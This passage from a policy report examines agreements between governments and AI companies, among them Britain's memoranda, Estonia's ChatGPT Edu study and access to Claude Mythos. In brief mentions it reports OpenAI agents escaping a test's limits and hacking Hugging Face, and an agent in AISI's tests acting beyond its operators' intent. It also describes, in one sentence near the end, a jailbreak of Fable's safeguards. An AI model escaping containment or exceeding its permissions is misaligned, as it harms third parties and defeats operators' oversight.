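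Indonesia was in a stronger position than Zimbabwe because the flu network was not paying for Indonesian patients' daily medicines. In 2011, after more than four years of negotiation, the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which covers only influenza. Public Citizen describes it as using legal guarantees to get vaccines and other products to vulnerable populations according to need.

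The WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, is meant to extend the idea to other diseases through a pathogen access and benefit-sharing system. Benefit sharing means that those who use samples or data must return part of what they make from them to the suppliers. But member states adopted the agreement without the annex that sets out this system, and the agreement cannot enter into force until they finish the annex.

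In July 2026 a group of African states proposed that manufacturers set aside 20% of production during a health emergency, donating half of it and selling the other half at cost. The WHO would distribute the products by need, whichever country had supplied the samples. This would avoid arguments over whether a vaccine came "primarily" from one country's virus. Companies would also have to sign contracts with the WHO. South Centre's *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025) calls this demand a core part of the African position. A group of European states made a different proposal. Patnaik reported in early December that countries were still holding informal talks in Geneva.

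The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO and left a year later. It is taking no part in the WHO's pandemic talks. Its template for specimen-sharing agreements lets countries join other sharing systems only if this does not interfere with their obligations to the United States. An American company could therefore get samples from the US government without signing a WHO contract. Michel Kazatchkine, a member of an independent panel on pandemic preparedness, told negotiators that the bilateral deals "will undermine the multilateral system", according to Devex's *US template for bilateral health deals bypasses WHO pandemic negotiations*.

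Public Citizen suggests that African governments jointly put samples and sequences into shared databases instead of sending them directly to the United States. The template seems to allow this only for sequences, and only if the United States requests it. Governments could also ask together for the better clauses that Uganda and Nigeria won, and buyers of AI might also negotiate jointly. But a country that needs HIV drugs next month has a strong reason to settle alone.

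The United States needs the samples too, especially now that it has lost access to the WHO's outbreak network. When Ebola spread in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2026, Psaki said that the United States needed data and samples from all nine of the country's neighbours. In June, five of the nine had no health agreement with the United States. South Sudan, Tanzania and Zambia have since signed, but the Tanzanian and Zambian health ministers say that their countries did not agree to share samples.

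## Britain's agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2025 Britain signed memoranda of understanding with three developers of the most capable AI models: Anthropic in February, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. None of the three texts ties access to AI to access to data, unlike the American health agreements in Africa, which tied aid to data in writing. The DeepMind memorandum comes closest, because its promise of priority access to the company's research tools for British scientists is immediately followed by a sentence about preparing datasets for AI. Britain's early access to unreleased models seems to depend more on the testing skill of its AI Security Institute (AISI) than on public-sector data.

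### Comparing the three texts

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, signed the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and his successor, Liz Kendall, signed the one with Google. In 2025 their department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*.

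| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | AI tools to help people find government information and services online | Uses across government, possibly including justice, defence and education | A possible "Gemini for Government" and a version of Gemini, Google's AI model, for England's school curriculum |
| Priority access | None | None | Science tools for UK researchers and frontier models for AISI |
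| Work with AISI | Continued joint research | A possible "technical information sharing programme" | Joint research and more exchange of technical information |
| Public-sector data | One mention of UK "data assets" | No mention | Joint work on priorities for AI-ready datasets, and no personal data without a separate agreement |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |

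DeepMind promises that British scientists "will receive priority access" to its latest science tools. These include AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, and AI co-scientist, which suggests hypotheses and research plans. The memorandum does not specify whom British scientists would have priority over, whereas the American template for virus samples gave countries a place in the queue. The government's press release, *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth* (2025), refers to DeepMind's "existing" models, and priority access to a model is worth little if scientists elsewhere can already use it. The release also says that the department and the company "will now work together to determine priority access", so they had not settled what priority would mean when they signed.

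Under its agreement with Britain, DeepMind will keep working with the government and scientists to identify priorities for AI-ready datasets in fields such as fusion energy. AI-ready datasets are cleaned, labelled and formatted well enough for AI software to use. Britain does not commit to supplying any dataset or to giving DeepMind sole use of one. But DeepMind gets a say in which datasets the public sector prepares first, which could be valuable even if its competitors can use them afterwards. For example, DeepMind makes a weather-forecasting model, WeatherNext, so it would benefit from better weather data even if competitors had it too.

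The agreement does not make the scientists' access conditional on the datasets. If Britain never prepared any fusion data, it would not be breaking a condition, but DeepMind could still withdraw because the agreement is not binding.

The ban on processing personal data without "an appropriate data sharing agreement" adds less protection than it seems to. The law already requires a binding contract before a company processes personal data on a public body's behalf. The clause also does not cover data that counts as anonymous, and it sets no terms for a later agreement. The Royal Free had an information sharing agreement with Google and still broke data-protection law.

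In two of the three deals, the company makes the clearest offer of data. Anthropic's memorandum says the company's Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models, will help inform British policy. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says DeepMind will share "proprietary models, data and ideas" with the institute.

### Foxglove's and Onwurah's objections

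Martha Dark, co-executive director of the digital rights group Foxglove, called the OpenAI agreement "hopelessly vague". She said the government's "treasure trove of public data" would be enormously valuable to OpenAI for training the next version of ChatGPT, according to the BBC's *OpenAI and UK sign deal to use AI in public services*. The BBC also reported that the deal could give OpenAI access to government data and mentioned a possible "information sharing programme".

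The memorandum's full phrase is "technical information sharing programme". It appears in a section on the capabilities and security risks of AI models, as a possible extension of OpenAI's work with AISI, so it probably refers to information about models. The text never mentions public data and therefore does not directly support the fear that Britain agreed to supply records for training.

Dark's criticism that the agreement was vague was better founded. Much of what the two sides planned only "may" happen, and the areas they list include justice, defence and security. An AI system cannot help a court or a ministry without receiving some of its documents, so OpenAI could acquire government data through ordinary use even though nobody offered it any. Whether it could train models on those documents would depend on the contract for each service.

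The government publicly justified the OpenAI deal on the grounds of growth and better services. Five months later, it included a clause on personal data in the DeepMind memorandum. The clause may have been a response to critics, but the memorandum needed one anyway because it mentions datasets.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, has pressed ministers on how well they manage data and how far they rely on companies' goodwill. In December 2025 she asked Kendall to assess the standard of data management across government. Kendall (2025) replied with a list of policies and standards under development. She did not mention the three memoranda, although she had signed the DeepMind one days earlier. She listed access to data among the "levers" that a new unit, with up to £500 million, could use to help British AI start-ups. Ministers evidently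 see data as something they can offer companies, though in this letter they were offering it to British ones.

Onwurah wrote again in September 2026, to the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough. She also called it "a clear conflict of interest" that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying job at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research.

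Three days later Narayan told parliament that existing security measures and monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) he listed spending on security and possible changes to guidance, but no requirement that developers submit their models for testing. The memoranda support Onwurah's concern about voluntary commitments, since Britain could not enforce any of their promises, but they are not relevant to Clifford's position.

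### The National Data Library

Foxglove's treasure trove would be easiest to hand over if the government gathered it in one place. Despite its name, the National Data Library did not do this when it launched in June 2026. The government has committed over £100 million to the library, according to DSIT's *National Data Library* (2026), but the site it launched was a rebuilt version of data.gov.uk, a catalogue of open data dating from 2010. *The National Data Library* (Lanman and Panayotova, 2026), written by two members of the team, explains that the site links to other public bodies' files and does not hold them centrally. At launch it offered only non-personal, aggregated data, according to Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026).

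In October the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many datasets the library had made available to commercial developers, and how long they had waited for access. The minister Stephanie Peacock replied, in *Research* (Spencer and Peacock, 2026), that it had over 80 pages of curated collections and listed more than 46,000 other datasets. Anyone, including companies, can use them, usually without asking permission, though a few publishers require a licence. Because the data is open, Britain can hardly trade it for early access.

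Computer Weekly reported that it was still unclear at the start of 2026 whether some users would have to pay. Peacock's answer suggests that access is mostly free for now.

Poor data quality has been a bigger obstacle for AI developers than permission. In March 2026, researchers tested official data with the trial platform NDL-Lite and found poor labelling and outdated records. When AI tools could not reach or interpret an official dataset, they used news articles or commercial databases instead, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK public data not yet usable for AI* (2026). National Data Library staff have since removed 60,818 broken links, which helped cut the share of links that fail from over 30% to about 7%.

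The government is preparing two data collections specifically for AI. They are the National Archives' legislation and case law, which could support cheap legal advice for small businesses, and weather and climate data from the Met Office, the national weather service. DSIT's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance* (2026) does not reserve either for a particular company. By April the Government Digital Service, which runs the government's shared online services, had found the legal data close to ready. Its *Data maturity* (2026) describes experiments with the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI applications query outside databases. An assistant connected this way can check the current text of a law instead of relying on what it learned in training.

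Museums and archives are to sell AI developers licences to their digitised collections through a planned marketplace, the Creative Content Exchange. The Natural History Museum and the Imperial War Museums are among the institutions in the pilot. techUK's *Government plans to maximise public sector data* gives summer 2026 as the target for a working platform. The government wants money for this data rather than early access to technology, and will sell to any buyer.

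Since September 2024, the Department for Education has also run a store of lesson plans and assessment materials for companies that build teaching software. DeepMind's curriculum version of Gemini could presumably use these materials, though the memorandum does not mention them.

None of this resembles the hospital records that DeepMind once received from the Royal Free. Such records will come under a separate Health Data Research Service, a single secure point of access to regional and national health datasets. The government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, are providing up to £600 million for it. It is due to start work by December 2026 and to be fully running in December 2030. Dark's warning applies better to this service than to the library, and much will depend on the terms the service sets for companies.

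The National Data Library may eventually cover more than open data. Its October roadmap (National Data Library, 2026) lists this under "Later", a heading for aims the government has not committed to. Hosting data and providing tools to exchange it are outside the project's scope for now.

A reorganisation has also made it harder to trade data for AI. Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT in July 2026 (Saran, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, 2026). AI policy and data policy now sit in different departments, and *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (Civil Service World, 2026) warns that this will make good decisions harder. Narayan, who deals with the AI companies, works in the Cabinet Office and the business department, while Peacock is responsible for the library at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, so any minister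 who wanted to offer the library's data for early access would need a colleague's agreement.

### What the companies have delivered

OpenAI's memorandum had led to very little by early 2026. Seven months after the announcement, DSIT confirmed that it had "not undertaken any trials" under the memorandum, in reply to a freedom of information request from Valliance, an AI consultancy (UKTN, *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU*, 2026). Civil servants were nevertheless using OpenAI's models, because the government had built them into Humphrey, its set of office tools, before Kyle signed the memorandum.

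Anthropic's memorandum led to a more definite project, an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. DSIT invited bids in August 2025, and Anthropic won the open competition. The notice, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), put the estimated value of the contract at £0. It marked the work as particularly suitable for small businesses and charities, but few of them can afford to build government software without payment.

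Anthropic describes the assistant as one of the first major outcomes of its work with DSIT since the memorandum. The memorandum was not supposed to affect procurement, and an open competition is a reasonable safeguard. But by then Anthropic had spent six months discussing online public services with the department that would judge the bids, which may have helped its bid.

The assistant runs on Anthropic's model Claude and is meant to start by helping jobseekers with career advice and referrals to training and support. It remembers earlier conversations, so it will create usage data about people who may mention an illness, a debt or a criminal record. Anthropic says that users will control what the assistant remembers, that they can opt out at any time, and that the assistant will follow British data-protection law. Anthropic does not say in its announcement whether it may use the conversations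 to improve its models. Permission to do so could be worth more to Anthropic than anything in the National Data Library, because its competitors could not download the conversations.

The £0 price, like the $1 deals in the United States, may be a way to win a paying customer. Anthropic's engineers are working alongside civil servants so that the government can eventually maintain the assistant without them. This should reduce lock-in, although the government would still need Claude or a model to replace it. The notice listed 1 October 2026 as the contract's expected end date, with a possible extension to April 2027. It is unclear whether the government extended the contract, or how many jobseekers have used the assistant.

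DeepMind's promises are harder to check. The company planned to open an automated laboratory in Britain in 2026, where robots and AI would search for new superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. The government does not appear to have published a list of the scientists who received priority access to DeepMind's tools, or to have said how much sooner they got them.

### What the AI Security Institute offers developers

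Britain's most valuable early access is to unreleased models. AISI, which the government set up in November 2023, tests them for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for weaknesses in their safeguards. Developers can then fix some of the problems before the public or criminals find them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

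Britain does not seem to be trading public-sector data for this access. DeepMind has let AISI test its most capable models since November 2023, two years before the memorandum and well before the National Data Library opened. The company lists joint research and shared expertise as the partnership's benefits. One project will look for ways to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Another will simulate real jobs to help predict how AI might affect employment.

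AISI can also draw on government knowledge that a private tester lacks, because it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency. Several other countries' institutes use AISI's free testing software, Inspect, so a developer that works with AISI learns about methods it will meet elsewhere. Cooperating voluntarily may also help a company persuade ministers that they don't need to legislate.

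AISI has weaknesses as a partner, though. One of the summer's incidents happened in its own tests, when an AI agent with internet access took actions its operators had not intended. AISI stopped the work, published an investigation and began tightening its controls, but a developer might still reasonably hesitate to hand over an unreleased model. Developers can also choose other testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits.

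### The White House's request

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. In early September 2026, Anthropic for the first time released a model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without giving it to the institute beforehand, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them.

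*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House asked for a US review of models before the British institute tests them. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and gave as one reason "Because they're American companies". The US government had already blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreigners in June. The White House made the request even though the US and Britain had agreed in an earlier technology deal to advance the partnership between their testing institutes (White House, *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*).

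Anthropic did not break its memorandum with Britain by withholding Mythos 5.1, because the memorandum commits it only to joint research with AISI. OpenAI's memorandum does not promise access to models either. Google did promise "priority technical access" to its models, but the reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they do not show whether Google would keep that promise if Washington made a similar request.

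The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the United States had dropped the request by 11 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access from the date of Politico's report. Anthropic had begun withholding Mythos 5.1 at least two weeks before Politico's report, so the institute probably went without that model for a month or more.

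Narayan, who had lobbied for the reversal, gave some of the credit to a summit King Charles hosted for ministers and technology executives. No public account suggests that Britain offered data to regain access. When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

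In *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told parliament on 3 December that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". He did not say whether AISI gets every model. Parliament could require developers to submit their models before selling them in Britain, but an American company would then have to choose between selling in Britain and following its own government's wishes.

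## Agreements between AI companies and Estonia, Rwanda and Australia

OpenAI's arrangement with Estonia is closer to a trade of citizens' data than Britain's memoranda are. The company supplies upper secondary schools with a version of ChatGPT, studies how pupils learn with it, and receives usage data from their chats. Rwanda has a memorandum with Anthropic covering health, schools and government programmers, but Anthropic's announcement gives no details about data. In Australia, by contrast, Anthropic has agreed to give the government figures on how people use Claude.

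### ChatGPT in Estonian schools

A private foundation, TI-Hüpe (AI Leap), runs the Estonian programme. The state pays half the cost, and companies and other donors pay the rest. The main product is an app for pupils in grades 10 and 11, built on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for schools and universities. Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to make the app question pupils instead of just giving them answers, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*.

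OpenAI (2026) announced in May that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students" in Estonia. The foundation TI-Hüpe (2026) reported for the same month that it had invited 19,674 pupils, 12,417 had opened an account and 5,705 used the app in a month. Some pupils complained that the app asked too many questions and that ordinary ChatGPT was better. OpenAI therefore gets less data through the schools than its announcement suggests. It may get more from the same pupils through ordinary ChatGPT, which they can use at home without the protections Estonia has set for schools.

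### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes the research method, which the company developed with the University of Tartu and Stanford University. One program picks out the parts of a pupil's chat with the model where the pupil is learning something and labels them, for example as correcting an error. Another scores whether the pupil reached their goal and whether the model followed good teaching practice. A third compares the pupil's chats over several months to look for changes in persistence or planning.

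Pupils also take tests of memory, creativity and critical thinking inside ChatGPT. Schools or governments can add exam results and attendance records, though OpenAI does not say whether Estonia has supplied any.

OpenAI says all the data is de-identified. But to follow one pupil for months, it has to keep that pupil's chats linked, so it needs person-level data as well as class averages. Removing the name from an account also doesn't remove what the pupil has written. Ivo Visak, who heads the foundation, told GovInsider that pupils use AI tools like "diaries", mixing schoolwork with personal matters.

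The chats are especially useful to the researchers because they could not run the ideal experiment, in which schools would be chosen at random to get the app. Jaan Aru of the University of Tartu said in October 2025 that this was impossible for political and ethical reasons, according to minutes from the Estonian Academy of Sciences (Eesti Teaduste Akadeemia, 2025). The researchers planned to follow pupils' results over the school year and use machine learning to look for changes in motivation and reflection in their chats. OpenAI says the study includes nearly 20,000 pupils, while TI-Hüpe says it includes more than 9,000.

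### What OpenAI may do with the chats

When the programme began in September 2025, Estonian law gave schools no clear basis for processing pupils' data in AI apps. Parliament's culture committee added a legal basis to a bill on schools, and by spring 2026 Visak was describing the new rules as law. The bill's explanatory memorandum, Riigikogu's *Seletuskiri põhikooli- ja gümnaasiumiseaduse ning kutseõppeasutuse seaduse muutmise seadus* (2025), treats the school as the data controller and usually treats the app's supplier as a processor. The supplier may process the data only for teaching, so it may not use the data to train the app.

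The memorandum also requires apps to let pupils delete anything they entered that was not schoolwork. If an app cannot tell schoolwork from private chat, pupils must be able to delete everything, and school staff may not read any of it. Schools can keep account data for at most three months after a pupil leaves.

A footnote permits research despite the limit to teaching, because European data-protection law treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data. OpenAI wants its measurements to "create a mechanism to improve models based on those outcomes". If the study found that pupils persist longer when the model gives one hint at a time, OpenAI could rewrite the model's instructions for schools everywhere without training on any Estonian chats. This would improve its product using Estonian pupils' data, and it would probably be lawful if the study counts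 as scientific research. Training a model directly on the chats would be much harder to reconcile with the law.

Outsiders cannot check which of these uses the contract permits. Each school signs with the foundation, and the foundation signs with OpenAI. In September 2025 Margit Sutrop, a member of the culture committee, asked whether schools or legislators could find out what the foundation and OpenAI had agreed. Kristel Niidas, an adviser at the justice ministry, replied that the contract was not public because the foundation is a private body, according to the committee's minutes (Riigikogu, 2025).

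A year later, the Estonian data-protection authority, Andmekaitse Inspektsioon (2026), was still stressing the need to check whether an app's supplier uses people's inputs to train models or develop its service, and whether settings can prevent this. A school that cannot read the main contract has to rely on what the foundation tells it about these terms.

By May 2026, 130 schools had signed up for the pupils' app. The schools did not need consent from pupils or parents to process the data, because the law treats the processing as part of their public duty to educate. Pupils could decline to open an account, and more than a third of those invited had not opened one. OpenAI's terms for American schools are stricter. In a student data agreement signed in December, OpenAI (2025) forbids customers to let minors use the service without a parent's or guardian's consent.

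Estonian law did not set separate rules for the research. Niidas told the committee that the general rules on scientific use of data would apply.

Siibak (2026) points out in *Tehisintellekt hariduses* that public debate about AI in education includes adults' opinions far more often than children's. The foundation did organise discussions with pupils around the country on subjects such as loneliness, motivation and creativity, but its list of topics does not include what happens to the pupils' chats.

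Estonia may end up with less of this data than OpenAI. Minutes from the Estonian Academy of Sciences record a fear that the chats would be deleted before anyone in Estonia saved them. The foundation had little capacity to store them, and the data-protection authority objected to outside bodies, including the national research computing service, storing them instead. A second copy would give hackers another target, but without one Estonian researchers would struggle to check OpenAI's findings independently.

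Estonian text is another kind of data that AI companies could use, and the country's language institute wants to collect at least 15 billion words of it for training models. According to the same minutes, large international companies refuse to use text that might later cause legal disputes, so the institute would have to clear the rights before it had much to bargain with.

### What Anthropic has disclosed about Rwanda

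Anthropic has signed a three-year memorandum with Rwanda, its first in Africa to cover several parts of government. The company will support the health ministry's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and maternal deaths. Government programmers get Claude, the coding tool Claude Code, training and credits for using the models. The memorandum also formalises an education agreement from autumn 2025, which included 2,000 Claude Pro subscriptions for educators and a Claude-based learning companion for eight African countries.

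Anthropic's announcement does not cover data handling or link to the memorandum. How much this matters depends on the projects. Claude can help a ministry plan a vaccination campaign without seeing patients' records, but it would need screening records to find women who have missed cervical screening. Anthropic has not said whether Rwanda agreed to any work that requires patients' records, who would be the data controller, or what data the company could keep afterwards.

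Government programmers' prompts could be sensitive too, since they may show how a tax or identity system works. Claude Pro is a subscription for individuals, so how Anthropic treats a teacher's chats may depend on the terms the teacher accepted, regardless of what the government signed.

Anthropic may be offering the credits and subscriptions simply to win a paying customer, as with its £0 contract in Britain, so they are not evidence that Rwanda offered data in return.

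### Australia receives the data

Australia's memorandum with Anthropic, signed on 1 April, is public (Australian Government, 2026). The two sides plan to study AI's effects on the economy by "drawing on Anthropic's Economic Index", the company's statistics on Claude use, with a focus on natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. The memorandum also provides for "technical exchanges" with bodies such as Australia's AI Safety Institute.

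In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) made firmer promises. It said it would share Economic Index data with the government, share its findings on new models' abilities and risks, and take part in joint safety evaluations. It compared this with its arrangements in the United States, Britain and Japan, where safety institutes have had early access to models. The Australian text does not promise early access and is not meant to have legal effect.

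The Index draws partly on what Australian people and businesses type into Claude, so the government is receiving a summary of its own citizens' data. Sharing it takes Anthropic little extra work, since the company collects the figures anyway. Officials could learn from it which jobs are changing before a survey would show them. But the figures leave out people who use ChatGPT instead. If a government used the Index to judge whether AI was destroying jobs, it would be relying on a company that decides what to count and has an interest in the result.

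The memorandum does not commit Australia to supply public-sector data. Anthropic seems to want good relations with a government whose help it may need, since it is considering investments in Australian data centres and energy. It agreed to follow the government's expectations for data centres and said it would welcome talks on infrastructure planning. The memorandum rules out preferential treatment in procurement, grants and regulatory decisions.

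Sensitive Australian data may still reach Claude through research institutions. Alongside the memorandum, Anthropic announced AUD$3 million in credits for four of them. A team at the Australian National University is using Claude to analyse genetic sequencing data on rare diseases, and another project aims to speed up the diagnosis of children with genetic conditions. The memorandum does not cover how Claude processes this data, so patients' protection presumably depends on each institution's terms with Anthropic.

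### What OpenAI for Countries asks of governments

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a general offer to governments, in May 2025. It is part of Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI announced with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI (2025) offers to help a country build data centres, supply its citizens with a customised ChatGPT and set up a national fund for start-ups. The company wanted ten projects in the first phase and said it would coordinate them with the US government.

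Governments would pay for much of this with money. OpenAI asks them to invest in Stargate's global expansion and expects the start-up fund to include local capital. A data centre also needs land, electricity and permits, which the host government is best placed to arrange. Providing ChatGPT to every citizen would bring OpenAI many users.

OpenAI also describes investment in Stargate as support for "continued US-led AI leadership" and presents its technology as the alternative to authoritarian AI. A government that accepts the offer is therefore backing American AI over its rivals, at least in public.

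OpenAI does not ask for citizens' records. It says data centres inside a country will help the country keep control of its data and use it privately with AI. A government could accept the whole offer without sharing its hospital files.

Usage data became more important in January 2026, when OpenAI added Education for Countries, a programme for schools and universities. The first members were Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and the conference of Italian university rectors. OpenAI (2026) says national research on learning can inform "future technology design". *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026), by the head of OpenAI for Countries, describes working with governments "to improve our models and education tools". In Kazakhstan, 44,000 educators sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, though OpenAI has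 not said how it may use them.

In return, a government can get a version of ChatGPT adapted to its schools. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains that a local version can follow the national curriculum and use a different language or tone, but cannot change the balance of facts or remove OpenAI's bans on uses such as mass surveillance. In the same paper, OpenAI commits to protecting users' privacy but does not say what it may do with pupils' chats.

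### Did any of these countries barter its citizens' data?

Australia gave no data, so its agreement was not a trade of citizens' data for early access to technology. The OpenAI for Countries offer isn't such a trade either, because governments would mostly provide investment and political support in return. Nobody can tell whether Rwanda's memorandum is one without seeing it.

Estonia is a plausible example of a government trading citizens' data for early access to technology. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that its education deployments "begin as research partnerships", which comes close to making research a condition of the product. But the statement describes a programme for many countries and does not prove that OpenAI would have refused to supply Estonian schools without the study.

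Estonia could probably have got ChatGPT Edu without the study. OpenAI already offers the product to universities elsewhere and has an obvious interest in winning young users, and the foundation also had an agreement with Google. The study may have secured OpenAI's help in adapting the app, which a country whose language has about a million speakers might otherwise have struggled to get. The price is not public, so it is unknown whether the study also secured a discount.

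Estonia could offer OpenAI nearly a whole country's upper secondary schools using the same app, with university researchers able to compare the chats with what pupils learned. That is harder to find than a large volume of data. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, so a few thousand pupils add almost nothing to the total. The other members of Education for Countries may soon be able to offer the same kind of research. Jordan already reports that more than a million students use its AI assistant.

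Estonia's pupils have probably given OpenAI something of value, but there is no proof that OpenAI provided the app in exchange for their data. The foundation and OpenAI could settle this by publishing the contract's clauses on research and product improvement, as Israel published its data agreement with Pfizer, with the commercial details blacked out.

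## Who was allowed to use Claude Mythos in 2026

Estonia's schools can use their AI app only as long as OpenAI can supply it. In June 2026 the US government barred every foreign national from Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, less than two weeks after Anthropic had offered it to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. No government is known to have offered citizens' records for early access to Mythos, but any government that makes such a trade risks having the company's home government block delivery.

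Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June, and Mythos 5.1 in September. Fable 5, released together with Mythos 5, is the same model with stronger safeguards for general use.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, mostly American, and Britain's AISI |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces access for about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries |
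| 12 June | Nobody can use Mythos 5, but some early users keep Mythos Preview |
| 26 June | The US allows Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions |
| 30 June | The US lifts its export controls, but only approved American organisations have Mythos 5 |
| September | ENISA gets Mythos 5, while Mythos 5.1 goes only to American organisations |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for Mythos 5.1 |

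### Project Glasswing

Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Because criminals could use the same skill to break into banks and hospitals, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale and gave it to defenders first.

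Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing, which had 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that many other companies will have models of this class within six to 12 months, so partners had only that long to fix their software.

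Some experts thought Anthropic was exaggerating. The security specialist Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play", but he also thought people were right to worry, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Stanislav Fort, who founded a security company, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though that does not mean they could have matched Mythos's overall results. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June.

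The US National Security Agency had access from the start. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing in April, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Anthropic chose the partners itself at first. In late April, the White House opposed a plan to expand the programme to 120 organisations. An official cited the risk of misuse and a shortage of computing power, which might slow the service for federal users. Anthropic went ahead with a larger expansion on 2 June, after what it described as close collaboration with its partners and the US government.

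### The EU's negotiations with Anthropic

The European Commission, the EU's executive, began asking for Mythos soon after the announcement. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that by 11 May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. OpenAI had meanwhile begun sharing its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with EU authorities.

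It is unclear how much of the delay was Anthropic's choice. The White House opposed wider access at the time. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers and feared leaks and bureaucracy. AISI had a proven record, while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity".

European politicians tried to pressure Anthropic. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission calling for ENISA to get access, and a parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. The Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of the most capable models would start in August, and its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it would then ensure it got access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new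 model*.

Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask for the model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports. The two sides still had to settle the conditions.

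### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whether inside or outside the United States.

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, Americans included, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. An online service usually doesn't know its users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they now need to check users' nationality.

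*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early users, including Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview after the US order, while ENISA was among those cut off. The research firm Gartner called the order the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

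The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials seemed to have learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

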